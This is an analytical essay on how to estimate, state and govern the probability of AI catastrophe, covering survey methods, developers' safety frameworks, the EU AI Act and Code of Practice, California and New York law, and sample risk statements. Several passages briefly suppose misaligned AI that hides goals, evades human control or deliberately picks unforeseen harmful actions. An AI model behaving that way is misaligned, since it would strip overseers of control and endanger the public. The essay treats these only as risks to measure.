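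Suppose, for example, that the function squares each possible probability of catastrophe. The decision maker averages the squares and takes the square root. For the distribution with a median of 1% and a P90 of 10%, this person would treat the uncertain risk like a known risk of about 12%. Raising the probabilities to the power 1.5, which is less cautious, gives about 8%. Both are well above the P80 of 4.5%. A cautious decision maker therefore can't assume that P80 is cautious enough, and data about AI can't settle which function to use.

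Ellsberg thought his subjects' choices could be reasonable. Critics object that ambiguity-averse people may turn down free information, or make a plan and later abandon it without changing what they want. The case for caution is most appealing when one option has well-understood risks and the other doesn't, but AI policy rarely offers that choice. Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, gives the example of a deliberate slowdown followed by a pandemic that more advanced AI could have helped cure. The chance of that is also unknown, so an ambiguity-averse government would have to weigh one poorly understood risk against another.

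### Deciding whether to seek more evidence

The spread is also useful to a funder who cares only about expected value, because it shows what research could be worth. Suppose a safeguard would eliminate a catastrophe risk for $300 billion, and the funder again values the loss at $10 trillion. If the mean probability is 2%, the expected loss is $200 billion, so the funder shouldn't buy the safeguard.

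But the analyst with three possible frequencies might learn that the true one is 8%. The expected loss would then be $800 billion, and buying the safeguard would save $500 billion after subtracting its cost. The analyst gives the 8% frequency a 20% chance of being the true one, so a study that would reveal the true frequency is worth up to $100 billion.

Research has no such value if its results couldn't change the decision. If the safeguard cost only $10 billion, it would be worth buying even at 0.2%, where the expected loss is $20 billion. The funder should then buy it immediately, however wide the distribution is.

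### Bates's case for presenting the distribution

Bates argues that averages mislead people about AI risk and that funders should look at the whole distribution. Bates starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six steps must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build advanced AI. Multiplying the six averages gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

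Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer picked a random respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the six answers. A single low answer keeps the product low, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Bates calls the best estimate.

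The simulation doesn't support that last step. When the six answers are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, so it stays near 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that the simple average remains close to conventional estimates. The geometric mean is lower because it summarises the same simulations differently. A funder who accepted this distribution would face about an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, and would badly underspend by acting on 1.6%.

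Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. Bates quotes an example from the writer Scott Alexander that shows why the method works there. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. The average is misleading because the question is whether any civilisations exist. But if a coin toss decided whether the risk from AI was 100% or zero, the average would be 50%, which is the actual chance of a catastrophe.

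Picking answers from different people also loses the correlation between each person's answers. If half of the respondents say 90% for each of two steps and the other half say 10% for each, drawing the answers independently gives an average chance of 25% that both steps happen, but keeping each person's answers together gives 41%. Bates warns that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When the survey asked directly for the chance of catastrophe, the average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Correlation could explain some of that gap, though people also tend to answer broad and detailed questions inconsistently.

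The recommendation to report the distribution holds up better than the 1.6%. Bates suggests that funders prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk one, and spend more on finding out which they are in. Bates thinks this could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions. The reasoning is the same as in the $300 billion example, and it doesn't require anyone to lower their estimate of the risk. Bates is less clear about what to study, describing the most informative question in one passage as whether people could contain a hostile AI, and in another as whether AI will be easy to align with human goals. The spread also comes from disagreement among 42 people, which research may not be able to resolve.

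### Upper and lower quantiles under the EU AI Act

A regulator that sets a limit on risk also has to choose a percentile or leave the choice to companies. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts requirements on high-risk ones and leaves most others alone. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues find that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines set out a method for calculating it. A company whose system falls into certain high-risk categories can also argue, based on its own assessment, that its particular use poses no significant risk.

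The choice of quantile could easily decide whether a system passes. For the distribution with a median of 1%, the P10 is 0.1% and the P90 is 10%. If the limit were 2%, the system would pass at P10 and fail at P90 on the same evidence.

Judging companies on an upper quantile also encourages them to do research, while judging them on a lower one discourages it. Suppose new tests narrowed the range, so that the P90 fell from 10% to 5% and the P10 rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company would look twice as safe if judged on the P90 but twice as dangerous if judged on the P10. The disadvantage of an upper quantile is that it can block a harmless product from a company that can't afford the tests. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would at least show how much the result depends on the choice.

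They also read the Act as putting severity first, so that a regulator first asks how bad the harm could be and estimates its probability only if the harm is severe enough. The Act bans some practices, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places, without asking how likely harm is in each case. A regulator could treat the worst AI catastrophes the same way and require safeguards before anyone agreed on a probability. But nearly every advanced AI model could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, so the regulator would still need some idea of likelihood to decide which models to restrict.

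### Do developers state a numerical tolerance?

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes two forms a numerical risk tolerance could take. A developer could promise to keep the yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage below a stated percentage. If the damage is hard to measure, the developer could instead describe a harmful scenario and set a maximum probability for it. The first form limits one point on an exceedance curve.

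In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers' published frameworks for managing severe risks and found that no developer had set a tolerance that combined probability and severity. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company said how likely such harm could be before it would consider the risk unacceptable.

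Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries set their criteria by the severity and likelihood of harm, while AI developers decide in advance which model capabilities will trigger extra safeguards. Companies define their thresholds and risk tiers differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A capability threshold is easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, but it shows how much risk a company accepts only if someone has estimated the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

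Anthropic has rewritten its framework since Stelling and colleagues scored it. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy gives numbers for some capabilities. For example, one threshold is met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. For harm, the company's thresholds and recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but they give no maximum probability. Anthropic also promises to explain in regular risk reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The review's findings about other companies may also be out of date, since developers revise these documents often. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced the version of Google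 DeepMind's framework that the review covered, and the company updated that announcement in April 2026.

Anthropic's risk reports describe the level of risk in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company explains that it thought its main arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. This could mean that its mean estimate had risen while its median stayed the same, as in the table above, or that it had added a margin for caution, but readers can't tell which without numbers.

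Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risks from AI that automates research and found that the company had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low, and thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two readers could both accept the "low" rating while one takes it to mean a 1% chance and the other a 1 in 100,000 chance.

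Developers have a reasonable argument against publishing a numerical risk limit. Nobody can show that an estimate of catastrophe risk is calibrated, so a company could claim to meet a 1% limit by choosing convenient assumptions. A numerical limit would also need a confidence level, because the example distribution meets a 2% limit at its median but exceeds it at its mean and P80. Still, a stated limit makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues want one. A developer could also publish a limit and admit how poorly it can measure progress against it.

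### Who may accept the risk

A construction agency's analyst estimates the curve, and the funder chooses the percentile. AI developers currently do both. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", according to Stelling and colleagues. The board can reverse those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a risk report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway.

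These arrangements can catch mistakes and restrain an overconfident executive, but they give no say to the people outside the company who would be harmed. Almost none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed mentioned seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes the view, common in safety engineering, that regulators, users and developers all need to help decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Even this list leaves out people who never use AI but could die in a catastrophe it caused.

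Developers know the most about their models and can act fastest, which is the main argument for leaving the decision to them. This is a good reason for them to supply the evidence, but it doesn't give them the right to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. Similarly, a structural engineer's expertise doesn't give them the right to decide how many deaths from collapsing bridges a city should tolerate.

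Developers also argue that one company may achieve little by refusing a risk on its own. Anthropic says that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and all of them could then take a total risk that none would have accepted if they had decided together. To address this, Anthropic itself proposes that third parties govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

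An elected government has a better claim to choose the limit, because it can weigh the benefits of AI against the risks and voters can remove it. It could set a maximum probability for a defined catastrophe and say whether developers must meet it with their mean estimate or an upper percentile. Developers would estimate the risk, and reviewers such as METR would check the estimates.

Whoever chooses the limit should do so before anyone knows which models will meet it. Mowshowitz expects that a lab whose model crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Changes can be legitimate, since early thresholds are often badly worded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated definitions for two thresholds, one on automated AI research and one on new biological and chemical weapons. But a company that wants to release a finished model is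 poorly placed to judge whether its old limit was too strict.

National governments can't fully solve the problem of consent either. A catastrophe that began in an American data centre could kill people in countries that had no vote on the limit and received few of the benefits. Those countries could gain a say through an international agreement, but the governments involved would first have to agree on a tolerance, and some of them think the risk is negligible.

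## Writing the statement for the decision maker

Evidence about AI catastrophe is often too weak to support a P50 or P80, but a weaker statement may still be enough for the decision.

### Choosing a form

| Form of report | Evidence it needs | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | A full distribution, tested against past outcomes | Budgets, reserves and insurance |
| Lower bound | Sound estimates for some of the routes to harm | Showing that a risk is already too high |
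| Upper bound | A limit on every route, including unlisted ones | Showing that a risk is low enough to accept |
| Order-of-magnitude bands | Several weak sources that roughly agree | Deciding which risks deserve attention |
| Several models side by side | Models that answer the same question under different assumptions | Finding a policy that works under all of them |
| Scenarios without probabilities | A detailed, plausible chain of events | Emergency planning and testing defences |

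Jackson and colleagues argue that a risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. A government choosing which safeguard to fund first may need only a lower bound or a rough ranking. To enforce a limit on risk, it may need an upper bound.

Participants in their workshop suggested that many current models give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways that harm could happen. But a model's total is a lower bound only if its estimates for the ways it does cover aren't too high. SaferAI's cyber models omit most possible attacks but also ignore developers' safeguards, so an analyst would have to account for the safeguards before calling the total a lower bound.

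Upper bounds are harder to justify. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an engineered pandemic. If tests show that the model can't help with a step that every attacker finds difficult, the developer can argue for the bound without listing every possible attack. A bound on AI catastrophe as a whole would need an argument like this for every route to catastrophe, and nobody has a complete set of those arguments.

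Order-of-magnitude bands, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, let an analyst combine weak evidence without implying false precision. The expert panel's 2% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 and the AI models' 6% fall in the same band. The sceptical group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 0.12% and the concerned group's is 20%, which are two bands apart, so no single band covers both. A report can show such estimates side by side, with the assumptions that explain the difference. Otherwise, readers are likely to average the numbers or pick the one they like.

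### Scenarios with estimates attached

A scenario can be useful without a probability. For example, a hospital can rehearse its response to a cyberattack without knowing how likely one is. But a government can't use scenarios alone to divide a budget between cyberattacks and pandemics. A vivid scenario can also make an event seem more likely than it is.

*Dark Speculation* proposes combining scenarios with estimates. The idea comes from a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined terrorist attack, but not its probability. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. These details let insurers work out which of their customers the attack would affect.

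Under the proposal, an agency would write a similarly detailed story about an AI catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability of the event and the loss it would cause. The agency would add the resulting expected loss to the estimates for events that have already happened, publish the story and the new total, and then write another story. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. If the underwriters estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a $20 billion loss, the event would add $20 million to the expected annual loss.

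The writers and underwriters work separately so that a frightening story doesn't automatically get a high probability. The agency would still have to tell the underwriters to estimate the chance of any similar attack, rather than only the one described. An attack on those exact 20 cars has almost no chance of happening, so a total built from such narrow events would miss nearly all of the risk.

Nobody can check the estimated losses until a catastrophe happens. The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so the errors make the total less certain but not too high or too low on average. That assumption is doubtful because the underwriters have never seen an AI catastrophe and could all make the same mistake. The total also excludes anything that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that a hostile AI system might deliberately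 choose an action nobody has imagined, and suggests keeping some scenarios secret. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop similarly favoured sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted bodies.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In their AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a government must be able to justify to its citizens any restriction on their freedom, such as a limit on the release of downloadable AI models. A probability alone does not justify a restriction, so the justification has to come from the reasoning behind the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds of reasoning.

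Inductive estimates come from past cases. A car insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it chooses. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

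Deductive estimates come from a theory. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed because they have a good model of how the frequency of impacts depends on size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", read the forecasters' explanations and found mostly ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

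Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record can't reveal skill at judging very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They add that the logarithmic rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate.

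These numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one event in 100. A test restricted to rare events, such as bank failures, would be much faster. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting such events may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, and it is the better argument.

They accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because the events involved are common enough to test forecasters on. They say their objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe rests on the current evidence, and that better evidence could in theory change their minds. For now, they want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and to avoid restricting AI development.

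### What numbers add

Defenders of these forecasts reply that everyone who makes policy already estimates the risk, and that putting the estimates in words makes them harder to compare. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates, but without numbers nobody can tell what range they mean. They also predict that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay points out that uncertainty should weaken this claim too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, but that doesn't establish how strong the case for restriction must be when everyone could die.

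Numbers also show when opinions change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Newspapers were still publishing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it wouldn't. Readers could check the forecasters' accuracy within weeks, which isn't possible for a forecast of extinction by 2100. Judging people on their short-range AI forecasts instead doesn't help much, since in the tournament, accuracy on those forecasts had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk.

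A funder may not need a precise probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that the funder values at $10 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. In the tournament, at least three-quarters of the AI experts and at least half of the superforecasters gave extinction a higher probability than that. Most of them should therefore agree that this safeguard is worth buying, even though their estimates differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that all these estimates may be far too high, and no calibration test can rule that out. Still, the funder only has to investigate whether the probability of extinction is above 0.2%.

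### Harford's criticism

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging such probabilities helps people prepare. He notes that people make predictions for many reasons besides improving decisions, such as getting attention or building a reputation. He also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

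Harford also argues that even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider that much of it would be for laptops and game consoles, which the company didn't make. He thinks the company would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer, which is close to what *Dark Speculation* recommends.

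This criticism applies to any number reported alone, even a well-tested one. A P80 for cybercrime losses doesn't show whether criminals will mostly defraud pensioners or shut down hospitals, which require different defences. The remedy is to describe the main scenarios alongside the number. Harford still sees some value in forecasting smaller AI disasters, because people can observe the results and may learn something about larger ones.

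Narayanan and Kapoor's more limited argument has little force against percentiles for cybercrime, which happens constantly, or against scenarios and partial lower bounds based on observed attacks. It is strongest against a single extinction probability that a government uses to justify a burdensome restriction. It also applies to bands and side-by-side estimates of extinction, because these are still subjective probabilities, but they at least let the reader see the disagreement. Its force is intermediate for a catastrophe that kills a million people, because analysts can test some of the steps leading to it but have no record of the whole event.

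### Stating the evidence separately from the likelihood

Two risks can have the same probability but very different evidence behind them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, therefore uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors rate confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and amount of evidence and how well the evidence agrees.

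The IPCC's guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings made with high or very high confidence. Under that rule, a report on AI catastrophe would give no likelihood. This would prevent readers from mistaking a guess for a finding, but it would leave a funder with nothing to compare with the cost of a safeguard. A reasonable compromise is to give the probability and put "very low confidence" in the same sentence.

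Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser that breaks confidence into three parts: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. An analyst can report each part in a sentence. For AI catastrophe, the evidence is poor, opinions vary widely, and a single serious incident could change the estimate a lot. The last part helps a funder decide whether to wait.

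Words alone are a poor way to express likelihood. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to common phrases. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports what probabilities people in 24 countries thought IPCC sentences conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentences included the numerical range as well as the words.

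The IPCC's scale would need finer divisions for AI. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Numbers can cause confusion too. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. It may help to add a familiar comparison, such as that a 2% chance is slightly less than the chance of tossing five heads in a row.

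Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that the IPCC's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to press for low estimates, so it matters who writes the report.

### What the law requires

| Rules | What developers must report | Is a numerical probability required? |
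|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity of each systemic risk | No, a verbal rating is enough |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk assessments and serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | No |

The EU rules come closest to requiring a probability. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) tells developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from such a model. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a label such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI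 Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code already requires much of what a good statement needs. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks, explains its assumptions and uncertainties, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also allow a safety margin that accounts for possible errors and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is a calibration requirement, although the Code doesn't set a minimum score.

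Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, so a company could report a P50 and a P80, but for a date the cautious figure is a low percentile. If the P10 is next March and the P80 is three years away, a regulator should have safeguards ready by March. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that companies and the Commission have discussed combining such forecasts into an industry-wide view. Regulators could test the forecasts' coverage once the dates arrive.

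California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The assessments include risks from developers' internal use of their own models, and large developers must send summaries of these to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't give a percentage for this.

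Jackson and colleagues explain that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and to disclose safety frameworks that address severe harms, such as AI-assisted development of biological weapons. None of these duties involves calculating a probability, so a developer could comply with all three sets of rules without stating one. A government that wants comparable P80s would have to define them itself and ask developers for them.

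### A statement about cybercrime losses

The following statement uses the Forecasting Research Institute's published figures.

> If AI progresses rapidly, the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI for 2031 have a 50% chance of being at most $70 billion (the P50) and a 75% chance of being at most $93 billion (the P75). If AI progresses slowly, the P50 is $46 billion. These are median forecasts from AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. Reported losses for 2025 were $20.9 billion. We can't score the forecasts until the FBI publishes its 2031 total, so we don't know whether they are calibrated. They cover all reported cybercrime, whether or not it involves AI, and exclude unreported losses. We will revise them if reported losses grow by less than 14% or more than 28% a year between 2025 and 2028.

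The statement gives a P75 because the institute published one. An analyst whose funder needs a P80 could add the earlier estimate of about $100 billion and the assumption behind it.

The revision limits are based on how fast losses would have to grow to reach a given level in 2031. That is about 22% a year for $70 billion, 28% for $93 billion and 14% for $46 billion. Losses grew by 26% in 2025. Growth outside the limits for three years would be a good reason to ask the experts again, though it wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

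Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that updates should happen when new evidence appears, as well as on a schedule. Deciding in advance what evidence will trigger an update makes it harder for an analyst to ignore bad news.

### A statement about a population-scale catastrophe

For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the statement should give a probability instead of a P80 for deaths.

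> The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026 gave a 2% chance that by 2050 AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if rapidly. The 2% is the middle of the experts' opinions, not a level that the true probability has a 50% chance of staying below. We have very low confidence in this estimate, because no test can show that such forecasts are calibrated and other well-informed groups have disagreed by more than a factor of 100 about similar risks. The estimate excludes smaller disasters and any loss of human control that kills fewer people. We would raise it if AI matched the best humans at most cognitive work by 2030 or if a system caused serious harm while evading human control. We would lower it if developers could reliably detect hidden goals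 in their systems.

If a funder asks for the P80 death toll, the analyst should explain that it is below the threshold in this forecast, and could offer an exceedance curve instead.

An analyst could also put the AI forecasters' estimate next to the experts' 2%, but should give its date, because the Automated AI Risk Outlook updates its forecasts every week. Its median for 2050 was 6% at launch in September, while Harford's October column put the figure below 5%. A reader who saw both figures without dates might think one was a mistake.

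### A bad statement

An analyst who surveyed 40 experts might instead write this invented statement:

> The P80 for AI risk is 13.47%, so we can be 80% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is no higher than that.

| Words in the statement | Error |
|---|---|
| "The P80 for AI risk" | The P80 is unexplained, and the statement gives no event, end date or source. |
| "We can therefore be 80% confident" | The analyst has presented the spread of a panel's opinions as a probability. |
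| "13.47%" | The decimals suggest precision that a panel of 40 can't provide. |

The second error is the most serious. In this example, 32 of the 40 experts answered 13.47% or less, and that would still be true if all 40 were badly wrong.

The precision is false because people usually answer such questions in round numbers. If the answers on either side of the 80% mark are 10% and 15%, any figure between them comes from the analyst's software, and it could move by several points if one expert changed their answer. An honest version would be: "Of the 40 experts we surveyed in October 2026, 32 put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 10% or less, and the other eight put it at 15% or more."
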